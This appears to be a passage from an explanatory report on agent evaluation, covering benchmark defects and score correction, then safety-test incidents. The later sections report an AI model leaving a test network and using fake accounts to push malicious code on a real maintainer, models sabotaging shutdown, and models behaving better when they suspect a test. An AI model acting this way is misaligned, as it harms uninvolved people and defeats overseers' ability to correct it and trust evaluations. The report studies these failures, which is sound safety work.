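An error that doesn't recur in any sibling task may come from a defect in the original task or from something difficult about it. Recurrence is stronger evidence that the agent is at fault, but the same program builds all the siblings. If that program tends to leave a format requirement out of the instructions, the agent could fail every sibling for that reason, much as driving simulators can give the same result because they share a defect.

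### Time and memory limits

A task's time or memory limit may be too tight for an agent even if the reference solution passes, because the agent also has to explore to find a solution. When Buchanan and colleagues found such a limit, they aimed to raise it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed.

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8 per cent of runs when the system strictly enforced the stated limits, 2.1 per cent with three times the resources and 0.5 per cent with no cap. Tripling the resources prevented many crashes but didn't measurably raise the score. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a correct solution.

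Removing the cap reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4, because agents could use approaches that the cap had made impossible. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Whether the first group's failures are artifacts depends on whether the limit was deliberate.

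The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose by 1.54 percentage points with five times the memory, over 227 problems with ten runs each. An evaluator who runs each task once would have trouble detecting such a difference. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

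Time limits can matter more. Over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout, with rates from 18 to 68 per cent depending on the harness. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus 2, a simpler one. Most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues made the limit 32 times as long, so Terminus 2 was mainly slower, not less capable. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

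### Errors by simulated users

In customer-service tests, the simulated user can also cause false failures and false passes. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks with seven models playing the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent. They ran each task only once with each user, so some of the variation is due to chance.

The user broke its instructions in 24.4 per cent of the successful conversations. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. One user opened with its name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to request. Giving information early hardly changed the pass rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average when this happened, so the agent passed an easier test. When the user strayed from its goal, for instance by ending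 the conversation too soon, the pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average.

Other studies report far fewer errors. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found that only 4 of 194 conversations contained errors that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 incorrect replies out of 312. These rates aren't comparable with the 24.4 per cent, because Jain and Sandhu also count violations that help the agent or make no difference. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates user errors that helped the agent succeed from those that hindered it. An evaluator who examines only failed runs will miss false passes caused by errors that helped the agent.

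A simulated user can also follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong.

Whether users are simulated or human can affect how often failures are attributed to the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. It attributed 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users to the agent, and a substantially smaller share of those with people. The paper suggests that simulated users follow instructions more precisely or adapt more easily to the agent, so the agent is responsible for a larger share of the failures that remain. A developer who tests only with simulated users may therefore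 concentrate on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests and overlook its difficulties with real customers.

### Correcting a score for defective tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 40, for a recorded score of 60 per cent, and an audit finds that 12 of the failures were on defective tasks. The correct score is still 60 per cent if the agent would have failed all 12 without the defects, and 72 per cent if it would have passed them all. Without more evidence, the evaluator can say only that the correct score lies between 60 and 72 per cent.

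Dropping the 12 failures on defective tasks gives 60 passes out of 88, or 68.2 per cent. This assumes that the agent would have passed the defective tasks at the same rate as the others, which is about eight of the 12.

| Passes among the 12 without the defects | Correct score | Error from dropping the 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 8.2 points too high |
| 3 | 63% | 5.2 points too high |
| 8 | 68% | 0.2 points too high |
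| 12 | 72% | 3.8 points too low |

The assumption is doubtful if the defects are mostly in hard tasks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Anthropic's crashed runs and the earlier timer case also give reason to doubt it.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) applies this kind of correction to conversations between an agent and real people. Removing failures attributed to the user or the environment raises the success rate from 61 to 75 per cent, which implies dropping about 19 of every 100 conversations. Without those user and environment problems, the agent's success rate could have been anywhere from 61 per cent, if it still failed all of the dropped conversations, to about 80 per cent, if it succeeded in all of them.

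Dropping only failures also biases the pass rate when the agent passed some of the defective tasks. Suppose the example had 20 defective tasks and the agent passed eight of them. Dropping all 20 leaves 52 passes out of 80, or 65 per cent, about three points less than dropping only the 12 failures. The range of 60 to 72 assumes that every recorded pass is genuine. If five passes came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, the lower end falls to 55.

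The evaluator can narrow the range by repairing the tasks. Terminal-Bench's rules for new versions require only regrading after a change to the grader, and new runs after a change to the agent's environment. This is because an agent that never sees the grader's verdict would have done the same work under a corrected grader, but might have acted differently in a repaired environment.

Suppose five of the 12 failures involve only the grader, and three of them pass after regrading. If all the recorded passes are genuine, the score is between 63 and 70 per cent, depending on the other seven tasks. The evaluator then repairs those tasks and reruns the agent on them. If the agent passes one, the corrected score is 64 per cent, about four points lower than the score from dropping all 12.

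## Safety tests: the model's disposition or the test scenario

A defective task can make a capable agent look incapable, and the scenario in a safety test can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that attacks an outsider during a test may have a disposition to do such things, meaning a tendency that would show up in many situations. It may also have attacked because the testers blocked every legitimate way to finish the task.

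The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to consider both the model's disposition and the test scenario as possible explanations after a test in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was playing capture the flag, an exercise in retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it left the network and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

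AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

### What the testers had set

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. Cyber Daily adds that a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the conduct.

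Mythos 5 could not have reached a real maintainer without internet access, but it made the same decision to attack in later replays with a simulated internet. Internet access was therefore a but-for cause of the contact but not of the decision to attack.

In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, an outside evaluator had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The test gave those models false information, as with the car that couldn't see the pedestrian. AISI's system prompt contained no such statement.

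### What the replays changed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the most serious run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They summarised the record up to then, as the original test did whenever a record grew too long. They edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another language model with no internet access simulated the tools' outputs.

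They wrote 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran Mythos 5 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When they then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

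| Condition | July test | Replays | Effect on Mythos 5's decision to continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | on | imitated | still attacked |
| Cyber safeguards | off | off | not measured |
| Apparent legitimate solution | none | none | not measured |
| Statements that the target is real and unrelated | none | 0 to 16 | no reduction |
| Explicit ban on attacking | none | added in one set of runs | from 25 of 25 to 3 of 25 |

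Supplying the missing information changed nothing in these replays, so its absence was not a but-for cause of the attack. The missing ban was a cause in most runs, because adding it lowered the attack rate by 88 percentage points. The ban also included an instruction to undo what the model had already done to the maintainer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two instructions.

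All the replays start from one run that had already gone badly wrong, so the 25 out of 25 result is not a general rate for Mythos 5. In 34 of the 43 original runs, it took no unsanctioned action. The edited summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, alongside statements that its targets were out of scope, so a model that follows its own earlier plan might continue. The replays show how hard it was to stop Mythos 5 once it had begun, but not whether it would have begun if it had known from the start that the maintainer was real.

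Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour in the resumed task didn't change. If the attack had depended on a belief that nobody real would suffer, clarifications that changed the belief should have changed the attack too. This assumes that the model's answers reflect whatever guides it during the task, which is uncertain.

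### A feature and a disposition as joint causes

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same replays on other models. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, didn't continue the attack in any of its 225 runs. Replacing the model therefore prevents the attack, and so, usually, does adding a ban. Let D = 1 if the model is willing to attack outsiders unless someone forbids it, B = 1 if the instructions contain a ban, and A = 1 if it attacks. To a first approximation,

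A = D ∧ ¬B.

With D = 1 and B = 0, the disposition and the missing ban are both but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. Evidence that the scenario mattered is therefore no evidence that the disposition didn't. (The causal model is not AISI's, and the three attacks despite the ban show that the equation is too simple.)

People choose between two such causes by asking who departed from a norm, as with the professor who took the last pen. AISI said that it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed an instruction not to deceive people. It seems reasonable to expect such models to behave honestly without one, since a human security tester wouldn't need a written ban on attacking strangers, and many users of the same model won't think to write one. AISI (2026) treats the alignment failure as one contributing cause but still holds that a test environment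 must prevent harm however the model behaves.

A disposition should also appear in other scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each had a named target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking, in the model's reasoning |
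| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
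| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

This is much better evidence of a disposition in Mythos 5 than the replays of a single run. The last two rows show why a rate alone can mislead. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted a delivery, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected to fail, so it might attack in a scenario with fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit the record-length limit and ended early.

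Every scenario began with a history of failure, so the experiment can't show how much that history contributed. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the same challenges with a solvable task or a fresh start.

### The dispute over shutdown instructions

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a simpler test for much the same reason. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down when they requested the next problem. Palisade instructed them to allow this. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

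Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had also been told to work through all the problems, and nothing established which instruction took priority. When they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, they found it trying to finish what it took to be its main task. They kept the task and the shutdown mechanism but reworded the instructions to require the model to allow a shutdown even if this left problems unsolved. With the new wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown altogether.

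The rewording shows that these three models would not have resisted shutdown if the instructions had made the priority clear. The models may still have had a relevant disposition, since they put the task ahead of the shutdown when the instructions left room for it, and a different model might have allowed the shutdown under the same ambiguous instructions. The result also doesn't rule out self-preservation, because a model with a weak preference for staying on could still obey a clear order.

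Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested self-preservation more directly by removing the conflict between the assignment and shutting down. They asked the models to shut themselves down in the middle of the task, and the models always complied. A strong drive to stay on should have appeared here too. But because shutting down was now the assignment, an obedient model would comply even if it slightly preferred not to.

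Palisade replied that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation, and its later data support this. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. Models also obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Unclear priorities don't easily explain this, since models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight.

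The two sets of results are compatible because they involve different wordings and partly different models. If a model resists only when the instructions are unclear, both the wording and the model's disposition cause the resistance. If a model resists whatever the wording, the ambiguity is not necessary for the resistance, although the disposition could still be a drive to finish the task rather than to survive.

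Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again afterwards. This result fits self-preservation better than the earlier ones do. But such a dramatic sentence may also make a model suspect that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour.

### Suspicion of being tested

A model that infers its world is simulated may attack because no real person can suffer, and the test will then overstate the danger. The model may also infer that testers are checking its conduct and behave well for that reason, in which case the test will understate the danger.

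Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs on the 100 challenges. The later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

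A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two models attack in 60 per cent of runs when they don't suspect that their conduct is being tested, and never when they do. One suspects a test in 2 per cent of runs and the other in 90 per cent. Their recorded attack rates would be about 59 and 6 per cent, although both attack equally often when they don't suspect a test.

To measure this effect, an evaluator would have to change the suspicion and nothing else. The available interventions all change something more:

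- Swapping the model changes its suspicion and its values together, since both come from training.
- Making the scenario more realistic also changes the apparent stakes, the obstacles and the evidence about who would suffer.
- Telling the model that it is in a test, or that it isn't, gives it an instruction of sorts, and it may not believe what it reads.

Comparing only the runs where a model voiced no suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because those may be the runs where it thought least about what it was doing or where no tempting attack came up. A model may also be suspicious without saying so. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45 per cent of cases, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 per cent. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. An evaluator with access to a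 model's internals could try to suppress the suspicion directly, but would then have to check that this hadn't altered the rest of the model's reasoning.

Suspicion can also be an effect of the misconduct. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it called the maintainer simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what the tools had returned. In 18 of the runs it found evidence that the maintainer had no link to the exercise, and in one run it found evidence of a link. Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's reasoning "motivated reasoning", since every invalid argument they found favoured continuing. A causal model of such a run needs a separate variable for suspicion at each step, because an attack at one step may produce the belief that the agent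 uses to justify the next.

They therefore recommend counting misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning treats the world as simulated. Mythos 5 wrongly treated the world as simulated when it attacked a real person, and they cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned this way in 0.76 per cent of the company's real internal traffic. An agent that is unsure whether its target is real also bears some blame for the harm it risks.

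The recommendation is harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra. A language model invented its tool results, and Astra's reasoning described them as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. Astra's 32 per cent attack rate shows that it ignored the limits of its task, but is weak evidence of how often it would attack someone it believed to be real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and has to be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.
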